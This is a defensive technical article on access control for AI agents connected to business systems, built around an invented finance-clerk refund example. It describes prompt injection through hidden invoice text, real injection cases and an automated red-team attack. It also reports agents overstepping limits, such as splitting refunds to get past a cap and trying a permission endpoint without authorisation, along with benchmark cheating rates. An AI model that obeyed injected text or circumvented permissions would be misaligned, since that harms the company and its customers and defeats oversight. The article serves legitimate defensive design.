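# Narrow tool adapters and permission-aware retrieval for AI agents in business systems

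## How an agent on business systems goes wrong, and where checks can stand

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, proposing an action, reading the result and continuing until the task ends. Companies connect agents to customer records, invoices, email and document stores so that staff can ask for work in ordinary sentences. A chatbot's mistake gives someone false information, but an agent with access to a finance system can also send money out of the company by mistake.

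Model developers try to make the model harder to fool. A company that deploys an agent usually cannot change the model, but it controls the surrounding software, which determines what a search returns, which functions the agent can call and what values those functions accept. These checks are a form of access control, and the main ideas behind them were in print by 1988.

### The agent loop

In an invented example, a clerk in a finance department uses an accounts assistant, an agent with access to the company's invoices, refunds and email. The clerk may read customer invoices, refund up to 500 euros and write to customers on file, but may not read payroll.

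The clerk tells the assistant that Lindner Print claims to have paid invoice 2071 twice, and asks it to refund the second payment if the claim is right. The software around the model adds this request to the model's context, the whole text the model works from. The context already contains the system prompt (the company's standing instructions) and the tool list, which describes each function the agent can call. A search then adds the invoice and the payment record. Some systems run this search before the model generates any text, while others run it when the model requests it.

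From all this text the model produces a tool call, a request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here the function is a refund, and the arguments are the customer, the invoice number, a bank account and 80 euros. The call is only text, so nothing has been refunded yet. Ordinary software reads the call and either runs it against the finance system or rejects it. The software then adds the result, a booking number or an error message, to the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with an email to the customer. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without another tool call.

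Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, a design for checking agents' tool calls, put the same loop into symbols:

$$(r_t, C_t) \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad E_t \subseteq C_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \parallel (E_t, O_t)$$

At step $t$, the model $f_\theta$ receives the context $h_t$ and produces a reply $r_t$ and a set of proposed calls $C_t$. A controller outside the model selects which of these calls run, the set $E_t$, and adds their results $O_t$ to the context for the next step. The model samples its output from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the context, whoever wrote it, but the controller can block proposed calls. A company can therefore intervene at two points, when text enters $h_t$ and when the controller selects $E_t$ from $C_t$.

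### Three bad refunds

Suppose the company built the assistant the quickest way, with its own login that can read the whole finance system, including payroll, and book refunds of any size. The clerk's limits are written only in the system prompt.

Prompt injection occurs when text the model reads makes it follow someone other than its user. Suppose a customer sends in a disputed invoice with a note to accounts software in small grey type at the bottom. According to the note, a credit of 4,900 euros is due and must be refunded to the account below before anyone replies. The clerk asks only for a summary of the dispute, but the model reads the note with the rest of the page and proposes the refund.

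Such attacks also exist outside simulated offices. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found a web page with instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, aimed at any agent able to make payments, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). In a test closer to accounts work, OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an AI-run vending machine in its own office. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red cut the price of one item to 50 cents, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

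The second bad refund can happen without an attacker. The clerk asks the agent to refund 80 euros to Lindner, the customer search returns both Lindner Print and Lindner Paint, and the model wrongly picks Lindner Paint. The call looks normal because the amount is small, the customer exists, and the clerk has the right to refund either company.

An over-eager agent can also take a shortcut around a limit to finish its task. Suppose a customer has overpaid by 620 euros. The clerk may refund at most 500, so the case should go to a supervisor, and the system prompt states that no refund may exceed 500 euros. The model proposes two refunds of 310 euros, each within the stated limit, instead of referring the case to the supervisor.

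No one seems to have measured how often agents split refunds, but the testing company Gray Swan measures something related. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These percentages will not carry over to refund desks, which the scenarios don't cover, but a company that swaps one model for another may change this risk a great deal without noticing.

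### One check outside the model

The three refunds have different causes, and treating those causes would take a detector for hidden instructions, a model that is better with similar names, and some kind of training against shortcuts. But all three refunds must pass through the same software before any money moves, and the company can put a small program there. The program looks up the invoice and allows the refund only if the customer in the call is the customer on the invoice, the bank account is the one on file, the payment record shows an overpayment at least as large as the refund, and all refunds on the invoice add up to no more than 500 euros.

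The 4,900-euro payment fails the checks on both account and amount. The payment to Lindner Paint fails because invoice 2071 belongs to Lindner Print. The first of the two 310-euro payments is within the clerk's authority and goes out. The second fails because it would bring the total to 620 euros.

The program's checks don't depend on why the model proposed a call, so they work equally well against an attacker and a mix-up. They would still allow a mistaken refund if the model had opened one of Lindner Paint's invoices from the start and Lindner Paint happened to have overpaid too. But whatever goes wrong inside the model, this route cannot pay out more than 500 euros on one invoice, or anything to an unknown account.

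### Why the system prompt is not such a check

Writing the rules into the system prompt takes less work, and the quickly built assistant relied on that. But the system prompt is in the same context as the grey line on the invoice, and it can only make some outputs less likely, not impossible.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models don't inherently separate data from instructions, so the Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a comparable fix, as Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) recounts. In the Centre's view, defenders can at best make the attack rarer or less harmful.

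Prompt rules can also fail when there is no attacker. If a prompt forbids any refund above 500 euros, an agent can issue two refunds of 310 euros, 620 in total, without breaking the rule as written.

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, reach the same conclusion in guidance for companies that already run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes their summary: "The model is never the control." Their test for access is that an agent should not be able to pull up a record if the person it acts for cannot do so in the normal application.

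Some models have become much harder to hijack, but the problem remains. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its Opus 5 browser agent across 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes, though that result is still compatible with a true success rate of around 2% per scenario. Gray Swan's independent figures from December 2026, reported by iAfrica, show that the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gave way within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and the most vulnerable, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time.

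The number of attempts matters as much as the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. An attacker can send an accounts office far more than 15 invoices, since each costs no more to send than an email. At 0.2% each, a thousand poisoned invoices would produce about two hijacked runs. Attackers can also reuse successful strategies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models in a public competition and identified attack strategies that carried over between model families and worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested.

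Stating the 500-euro limit in the system prompt is still useful, because the model will then propose fewer calls that the software must refuse. But the limit has to hold even when the model doesn't follow the prompt, so a program should enforce it by comparing the amount with 500. That program may contain a bug, but persuasive text can't change its result.

### Older ideas about borrowed authority

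Computer scientists worked on this problem when many people first began to share one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which cover most of what the accounts assistant lacks.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the rights the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave accidents and errors as the main reason, so the principle applies to the Lindner mix-up as well as to an attack. The assistant's login violates the principle because it gives access to payroll, which the clerk's work doesn't require.

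With fail-safe defaults, a system denies any request that its rules don't allow. An omission from the rules then blocks a legitimate request, and someone fixes it after a user complains. If the rules listed what is forbidden instead, an omission would let a forbidden request through, possibly without anyone noticing.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including the fortieth refund of the day after 39 harmless ones. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because a person's rights may have changed since. They added that the system must have a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. An agent makes that hard, and an incident from the late 1970s shows why.

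Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output wiped out the billing records.

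Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. Blocking the compiler from writing to another directory would have stopped users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking SYSX by name would not have worked because the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. Blocking only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, including any added later. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. He called such a program a confused deputy because someone who lacks its authority can get it to use that authority for them.

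The accident was possible because of what is now called ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation for the action to succeed, because the system checks the program's identity but not whose purpose the request serves. The accounts assistant has the same weakness in a worse form. Hardy's compiler received the dangerous name from the user who ran it, but a model takes names from every document in its context, so anyone who can add a line of text to an invoice can supply one.

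Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no reference to it to give the compiler. Business software mostly relies instead on lists of who may do what, and the assistant's requests arrive under whatever identity the company gave it. How much the lists can protect depends on whether that identity is the clerk's or the assistant's own.

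### Four places for a check

A check that blocks every action stops every attack, so a useful test must also measure how much work the agent completes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures both, using simulated office software, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each security test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money elsewhere, and places the attacker's text where an outsider could have put it. Fixed code then inspects the state of the simulated accounts, because a language model judging the result might be misled by the same injection. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, measured with and without attacks. The first version had 629 security tests; *Assessing Automated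 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900.

Considering both a defence's block rate and the agent's task completion rate can change the verdict on that defence. PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more than a rival defence under one AgentDojo attack on a small model, Qwen3-4B. But the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports.

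An enforcement point is a place in the software that allows or refuses a request. The agent loop can have four, and the first is the search. If the search applies the clerk's permissions before any text reaches the context, payroll records that the clerk may not see never get there, so no injection can make the model reveal them. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filtering here for that reason, in guidance described by Help Net Security. The filter does not stop the agent from emailing the wrong person an invoice that the clerk is allowed to read.

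The next place for a check is the tool list. When the clerk only wants a summary, the software can leave out the refund and email functions, so the agent cannot carry out the instruction in the grey line on the invoice. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a version in which the model picks the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted text. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the attack success rate fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading while the attacks required writing. The method cannot remove tools that the user's task requires, such as the refund function when the clerk wants to issue a refund. In 17% of the test cases, those required tools were also enough for the attack.

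The third point for a check is the arguments of each call. Li and colleagues give the case of a user who asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a bill, while injected text proposes the same payment to another account. The tool and the amount are the same in both calls, so only a check that looks at the recipient, and at where that value came from, can tell them apart. On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, their system cut attack success from 21.2% to zero. It also lowered task completion by 2.0 percentage points when no attack was present, a small loss compared with what PromptGuard's users would face. Li and colleagues were testing their own design, and they caution that results on one benchmark do not establish robustness to other kinds of attack.

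The last place for a check is the business system itself. If the finance system enforces the 500-euro limit, the limit applies to the assistant, to any agent added later and to a script that bypasses the agent software. This is as close to complete mediation as the company is likely to get. But the finance system can only apply the clerk's limit if the request identifies the clerk. The quickly built assistant uses its own login, so a refund of 4,900 euros breaks none of the system's rules.

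## Deciding whose permissions the agent uses

When a finance system receives a refund request, it checks the rights of the account that sent it, so the choice of account determines much of what an agent can do wrong. The account may be the software's, shared by everyone, the clerk's own, or one that belongs only to the agent. A request can also carry both the clerk's and the agent's identities.

### Service accounts, user accounts and agent accounts

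A quickly built assistant uses a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The account is easy to set up and works when nobody is signed in, so it suits scheduled jobs such as matching payments to invoices overnight. But everyone who opens the assistant gets the same access, whether they run the finance department or work at reception.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes testing an agent that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried the permission endpoint, the address through which software changes access rights directly, although nobody had told it to and there was no attack.

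Vuppala doesn't say whether the attempt worked, but the outcome would depend on which account the agent used. A shared administrator account, which he calls the fast way to get a demo working, would have let the change through, and the log would have recorded it as an ordinary change by an administrator. He recommends a design in which the agent's connection can only look up access rights. A separate service, which the agent cannot log in to, changes them. Before launch, he would repeat the attempt as a test, with the same user and the same urgency, to check that the application rejects the change and the user's permissions stay the same.

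If the agent uses the clerk's own account, the clerk's limits apply to it without further work. The finance system rejects the 4,900-euro refund, and the agent cannot open payroll. But the log names only the clerk, so it doesn't show whether the clerk or the agent made a payment. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objects to shared credentials for this reason. The company also cannot suspend the agent without locking out the clerk.

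Giving the agent its own account lets the company identify the agent's actions in the log and switch the agent off. But if the finance system receives no other identity, that account is still a shared service account, and everyone who uses the agent shares its rights.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. A refund request then identifies both the accounts agent and the clerk it is acting for, so the finance system can check the permissions of both.

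### The overlap of three sets of rights

With both identities available, the company can calculate an effective permission, which is what the agent may do in one task:

$$P = U \cap A \cap T$$

$U$ is the set of operations the user may perform, $A$ is the agent's ceiling (the most it may do for anyone), and $T$ is the set of operations the task needs. The agent may perform an operation only if it is in all three sets. Where a permission has a money limit, the lowest of the three limits applies.

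Suppose the company sets the assistant's ceiling at 300 euros of refunds per invoice. The assistant also serves the payroll team, so its ceiling includes reading payroll. The clerk asks it to check the double payment from Lindner Print and refund 80 euros.

| Operation | Clerk's rights | Agent's ceiling | Task's needs | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and payments | All customers | All customers | Invoice 2071 | Invoice 2071 |
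| Refund, total per invoice | 500 euros | 300 euros | 80 euros on invoice 2071 | 80 euros on invoice 2071 |
| Send email | Customers on file | Customers on file | Lindner Print | Lindner Print |
| Read payroll | No | Yes | No | No |

The payroll row shows why a ceiling must not grant access by itself. The agent may read payroll, but only when acting for someone who may also read it. The ceiling matters more for the customer who overpaid by 620 euros. The clerk's limit alone allowed the first refund of 310 euros. A ceiling of 300 euros blocks it, but the clerk then has to book any refund between 300 and 500 euros by hand.

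The task's needs are the hardest part of the rule to establish. The company has records of the clerk's rights and the agent's ceiling, but for the task it has only the clerk's one-sentence description. If the model works out the needs after reading the invoice, the grey line at the bottom can cause it to include a 4,900-euro refund. It is safer to define the needs of each type of job in advance. For a double payment, a program could allow the agent to read one invoice, refund the surplus shown in the payment record and email that customer. Other jobs may need the clerk to confirm the action.

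A definition that is too narrow makes the agent fail at legitimate work. One that is too broad does limited harm, because the other two sets still cap the loss at 300 euros per invoice. Even an exact definition allows some attacks, since an attacker may want the same operation as the user.

### Tokens that name the clerk and the agent

The finance system needs a trustworthy statement of who is acting for whom. Many business systems use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without the person's password. An authorization server checks the request and issues an access token, a piece of data that the program attaches to its calls. The server usually signs the token so that the receiving system can detect changes to it.

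*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines OAuth Token Exchange, which lets a program trade one token for another. When the clerk signs in, the assistant's software receives a token for the clerk. It sends this token to the authorization server, along with a token that identifies the assistant and a request to use the finance system. The server checks both tokens and, if company policy allows it, issues a new one for the finance system. In the new token, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the clerk and the "act" (actor) field identifies the assistant.

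Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. They contrast it with impersonation, where the token identifies only the clerk and the finance system cannot distinguish the assistant from the clerk. The assistant's own token is optional in the exchange, but if a developer leaves it out, the result can only be impersonation, and the log again shows only the clerk.

Support for the "act" field also varies. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, one engineer's draft submission to the internet's standards body, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards don't define a consistent way to use the field across different kinds of token. Companies use private conventions instead, which may not work across different vendors' products.

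A token must also state what the agent may do. OAuth traditionally uses scopes for this, short labels for broad permissions such as reading a profile. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, a 2023 standard called Rich Authorization Requests, added a field for much finer permissions. Their running example is a payment of 123.50 euros to one merchant's account. The contents of a token for the Lindner refund might look like this:

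```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-114",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-assistant" },
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "exp": 1796000000,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "customer_refund",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "invoice-2071",
    "maximum": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "80.00" }
  }]
}
```

The field "aud" (audience) identifies the system that may accept the token, and "exp" gives the time when the token expires. The authorization server must refuse a permission request that contains an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value.

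Developers can still grant more than they meant to, because every action listed in such an entry applies to every data type listed. An entry with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" permits both actions on both data types. A program that should only read contacts and write photos needs two entries.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also point out that there is no standard way to decide whether one request covers more than another. Write permission may include read permission in one system but not in another, so the company has to program the rule for comparing requests for each kind of operation. Developers must also agree privately on what each type of request contains, although Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, has drafted a way for software to look this up.

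All these fields are useless if someone can forge the token. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The mail system treated the attackers as the account holders, though the attack did not involve an agent's account or a shared login.

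None of the four ways to identify an agent would have prevented the theft, because someone with a working signing key can create a token that names any user and any agent. Help Net Security describes guidance on the relevant defences, which are guarding the key, limiting what it can sign and verifying tokens properly. A company can also limit the damage from a forged token by storing the clerk's 500-euro limit in the finance system instead of relying on the amount in the token.

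### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents connect to business systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving language models access to tools. A program called an MCP server offers some of the finance system's functions to the agent's software, which connects to the server as a client.

*Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol standard, sets rules for the tokens that clients send to servers. A client that asks for a token must state which server it is for. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must not pass the token it receives on to another system. To call the finance system, for example, the server must use a separate token issued by that system's authorization server.

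Suppose the clerk's agent also uses a calendar server, and both the calendar and the finance system accept the same token. Anyone who broke into the calendar server could take the clerk's token and use it to book refunds in the finance system. If each system accepts only its own tokens, a token stolen from the calendar server works only on that server.

The ban does not specify how the MCP server should get its second token. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026), a developer's blog post, notes that the standard left this to whoever builds the server, and that a request to explicitly support token exchange on the user's behalf was still open. The July page says only that the server may act as an OAuth client of the system behind it.

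A developer's GitLab issue, *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, compares ways to comply with the ban on passing tokens on. A server can obtain its own token for each user, which is complex to build, or use a service account, which loses the user's identity. A company that chooses the service account can therefore comply with the ban and still end up with the quickly built assistant.

A product's support for MCP doesn't prove that it checks users at all. The previous version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorization optional and specified that servers running on the same machine as the agent should take their credentials from that machine's settings. A buyer should ask which identity the finance system receives when the clerk requests a refund.

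### Who is asking, and whether they still may

The refund function must apply the right person's limit. The software should take that person's identity from the clerk's signed-in session and attach it after the model has produced its call, so that nothing the model writes can change it. The function should not take the user as an argument, because the model would fill in that argument from its context, and a line on an invoice could supply the name of the head of finance.

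The tenant, a customer or business unit whose data must stay separate on shared infrastructure, needs the same treatment. An accounting service with 200 client companies may hold several invoices numbered 2071. If the model supplies the company's number, one wrong digit can expose another company's records, even without an attacker.

One person often has different account names in different systems. In Vuppala's design, a stored link connects the employee's sign-in to the right account in the other application. The company has to guard that link, because a wrong entry gives one person another's rights, and later permission checks won't catch the error. The service that grants access reads the account and the access level from the approved record and ignores what the agent reports about them.

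Access rights can change while an agent is working. Biometric Update describes an employee who moves off a customer's account between requesting access and receiving approval. The service should recheck her eligibility just before granting access, and pause if her eligibility has changed. Checking each call this way follows the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

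Token Exchange makes the repeated check more important. *RFC 8693* describes the exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the old token does not automatically cancel the new one. If the clerk leaves the finance department at noon and the agent's token runs until one o'clock, the agent can keep making refunds for an hour unless the finance system looks up the clerk's current rights. Short lifetimes narrow this gap, and the RFC's example token lasts one minute, but an agent on a long job must then keep requesting new tokens.

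### Passing work to a sub-agent

Some agents hand part of a task to another agent. The accounts assistant might give a 40-page dispute file to a sub-agent that writes summaries. The sub-agent should receive the overlap of the assistant's current permissions, its own ceiling and the needs of its part of the work:

$$P_{\text{sub}} = P_{\text{assistant}} \cap A_{\text{sub}} \cap T_{\text{sub}}$$

Here, the sub-agent can read one file but cannot make refunds or send email. If the file contains hidden instructions to pay someone, the sub-agent cannot carry them out. It may still repeat them in its summary to the assistant, which can make refunds, so the assistant's calls need the same checks as before.

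Token Exchange can record such a chain by nesting "act" fields, with the current agent in the outermost one. But *RFC 8693* requires the receiving system to ignore the earlier agents when it decides on access. Recording them helps investigators but doesn't reduce the sub-agent's rights, so the authorization server must issue a narrower token at every handover.

Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-security company Immuta, also argues for keeping the record. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he describes an employee who makes a legitimate request and later doesn't know which systems the chain of agents opened. If the log shows only a service account, the security team can't tell who authorised the access or why.

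### Should an agent inherit all its user's rights?

Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should not exceed its user's rights. The dispute is over whether it should have all of them.

The case for full inheritance is practical. The company already has a record of what the clerk may do, and nobody has to predict what each task will need. Those needs are hard to predict in a large organisation, and each missing permission either stops the work or produces a request for approval. These requests can also weaken security. NIST warns that people who receive too many of them learn to click "allow" without reading, as some already do when attackers flood them with login prompts.

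Scott thinks that companies should trust an agent less than the person who uses it, because it may finish a task in ways that nobody expected when the company granted the permissions. His employer sells data controls, so he has a commercial interest in this view, and he offers no measurements. But Vuppala's test agent did behave as he describes. NIST, which has no commercial interest, adds that agents work faster than people and may delete whole datasets by mistake if they have broad access.

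FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document stores. An agent that summarises documents from one store may need to read a single dataset, but it doesn't need to change records or search the other stores.

Narrow permissions probably suit acting better than reading. A ceiling on refunds firmly limits losses and gives the accounts department a little more manual work. When an agent answers questions from hundreds of folders, whoever chooses in advance which ones it needs will often guess wrong, so letting it read everything the user can read may be worth the risk. An injected instruction could then cause it to leak more, so such an agent should have few ways to send anything out.

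### Where NIST's work stands

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began consulting on agent identity in February 2026. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NCCoE asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how companies should issue and revoke the agent's keys. Comments closed on 2 April, and NCCoE received more than 600 responses.

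*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, was the next substantial result and set out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as a separate identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. The principles also separate the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what is allowed. NIST expects companies to combine several of these measures to stop a confused deputy.

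The principles are not yet a tested design, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all of them. The NCCoE plans demonstrations for companies and consumers. FedScoop reports that the NCCoE outlined one in September for agents in software development. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.

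## Replacing general tools with narrow adapters

A token can limit the clerk's agent to a refund of 80 euros on invoice 2071, but the finance system cannot easily enforce that limit if the agent's only tool is `run_sql(query)`. This is a general tool, which means it accepts open-ended input. It passes any command in SQL, the standard database language, to the finance database. To enforce the limit, a program would have to work out from the text of each command which records the command would change and how. A narrow adapter offers one defined operation with few arguments. A refund adapter receives the invoice number and the amount as separate values, which a program can compare with the limit.

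Even when an agent asks for permission, approving a general tool can allow more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a design for permission prompts in agents that use MCP, gives the example of a user who tells the software to always allow file searches in a sales project. The search tool can still search the user's other folders. Standing permission for a file tool covers both listing and deleting files, because the two operations share one tool name.

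### From a list of tasks to a set of adapters

Developers should start from what staff ask the agent to do, because a finance system can do far more than the accounts department needs from an agent. The double-payment task needs four operations: find the invoice, read its payments, refund the surplus and email the customer. A dispute summary needs only read operations. If none of the agent's tasks involves changing a customer's bank account, the agent gets no adapter for that, even though clerks sometimes do it by hand.

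Each adapter should have one effect on the business system. An adapter called `update_customer` that could change an address, a credit limit or a bank account would force the company to allow all of those changes or none. Reading and writing should also be in separate adapters, so the software can offer the agent one without the other.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system that also separates tools by their effects. A "read" tool has no side effects, and a "write" tool changes records within the caller's own area. A "commit" tool does something irreversible or wider in reach, such as publishing content to every shop in a chain, and always shows a preview before it runs. The tools that change records also use idempotency keys, which identify repeated requests. If the connection fails after a refund and the model sends the same call again, the system can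 use the key to avoid paying twice.

Developers then decide whether the model or the server supplies each value an operation needs. The server should supply any value that it can look up and that an attacker would want to change. For a refund, it takes the clerk's identity and company from the signed-in session, the bank account from the customer's file and the currency from the invoice. For an email to a customer, it takes the address from the same file. Even if the grey line on the invoice gives a different bank account, the model cannot pass it to the refund function, which has no argument for one.

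The server could even fill in the amount. The payment record shows how much Lindner Print overpaid, so an adapter called `refund_surplus(invoice_id)` could calculate the 80 euros, and the model would choose only the invoice. The clerk would then have to book partial refunds by hand. Server-filled values always reduce flexibility somewhat, and they depend on accurate records. If someone has already put a fraudulent bank account in the customer's file, the adapter will send the refund to that account.

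The adapter should also return as little as the task allows. Every field it returns enters the model's context, where an attacker may get the model to repeat it elsewhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege to returned data as well as to the tools the agent can see, the need for each call, the arguments and the rights a sub-agent receives. Leaving out free text also keeps the grey line from reaching the model during a refund task, since a refund requires the invoice total and the payments, which the adapter can return without the text of the invoice.

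Passwords and keys for the finance system stay inside the adapter. When the model requests a refund, the adapter logs in and books it. Because the passwords and keys never enter the model's context, injected text cannot make the model reveal them.

### What an attacker can request before and after

Here is a sketch of two adapters that could replace `run_sql` for the clerk's task:

```python
def get_invoice(invoice_id, *, session):
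    inv = finance.read_invoice(invoice_id, session.tenant, session.user)
    return {"customer": inv.customer.name, "total": inv.total,
            "paid": inv.paid, "refunded": inv.refunded}

def refund_invoice(invoice_id, amount, *, session):
    inv = finance.read_invoice(invoice_id, session.tenant, session.user)
    check_refund(inv, amount, session)      # surplus and refund limits
    booking = finance.book_refund(
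        invoice=inv.id, amount=amount, currency=inv.currency,
        account=inv.customer.account_on_file,
        user=session.user, agent="accounts-assistant")
    return {"booking_number": booking.number}
```

The tool list shows the model only `get_invoice(invoice_id)` and `refund_invoice(invoice_id, amount)`. The surrounding software supplies `session`. If `check_refund` finds a problem, it stops the function before any money moves.

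Suppose the finance database has 40 tables and 10,000 invoices, 25 of which customers have overpaid. The login behind `run_sql` has full access, so an attacker who controls the model's output can read, add, change or delete rows in every table, a total of 160 combinations of table and operation. One command can copy all the invoices or replace every customer's bank details.

The two adapters need five of those combinations. They read invoices, payments, customers and earlier refunds, and they add rows to the refunds table. The agent can still refund at most 300 euros per invoice, so an attacker could trigger at most 25 × 300 = 7,500 euros of refunds. All of that money would go to the accounts on file for customers who had overpaid.

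| Open to an attacker | `run_sql` | Two adapters | Two adapters, limited to the Lindner task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and operation combinations | 160 | 5 | 5 |
| Invoices to read | 10,000 in one call | 10,000, one per call | 1 |
| Refunds | Any amount to any account | Up to 7,500 euros to customers who overpaid | 80 euros to Lindner Print |
| Payroll | Read and change | No access | No access |
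| Customers' bank accounts | Change all | No access | No access |

The adapters protect much better against theft than against snooping. Unless the company limits the agent's access to the invoices its task requires, an attacker can still have it read one invoice after another, because the clerk is allowed to read them all. A cap on the number of invoices per task would slow the attacker down, but it would also hinder a clerk who needs a monthly overview.

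These numbers hold only if the adapters are as narrow as they look. To save work, a developer might add a `filter` argument to `get_invoice` and paste its contents into an SQL command. The model, or whoever controls it, could then write database commands again, through a tool whose name suggests it can only look up an invoice.

### A contract for each action

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a general form for such adapters. Its Bounded Autonomy Layer is software that sits between a language model and a business application, and Sohail and Haider built it into a working client-management system. The application's developers write a typed action contract for each operation the agent may request. The fields below come from the paper, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented refund.

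| Field | Contents | Example for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | The action's name and purpose | `refund_invoice`, "Refund a surplus payment" |
| `inputSchema` | The arguments the model may fill in, and their types | Invoice number, amount |
| `permission` | A test of the user's rights in the application | May this clerk create refunds? |
| `validate` | The checks that the application also applies to work done by hand | Does the amount fit the payment record? |
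| `execute` | The function that carries out the action through the application's own services | Book the refund |
| `requestRule`, `responseRule` | Constraints on how the model interacts with the user | Ask for a missing invoice number |
| `finalUserFacingSuccess`, `finalUserFacingError` | Templates for reporting the result | "Refund booked" or "Refund refused" |

Developers derive `inputSchema` and `validate` from the same definition in the application. Otherwise, someone might make a field required in the application but not in `inputSchema`, and the model would keep sending incomplete requests. The `execute` function calls the same service as the application's screens, so the company doesn't maintain separate rules for the agent. After creating a client, for example, `execute` returns only the client's ID, name and a link.

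The model works from a published list of function names, descriptions and input schemas, while the functions and their permission checks stay in the application. Because an operator has to publish each new version of the list, a developer who adds a function to the application doesn't accidentally make it available to the agent. The operator can also go back to an earlier version.

Before the model sees the list, the software shortens it for the current user. It goes through the registered actions, runs each `permission` test against that user's rights in the application, and keeps only the actions that pass:

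$$G(u) = \{\, a : \text{permission}_a(u) \text{ returns true} \,\}$$

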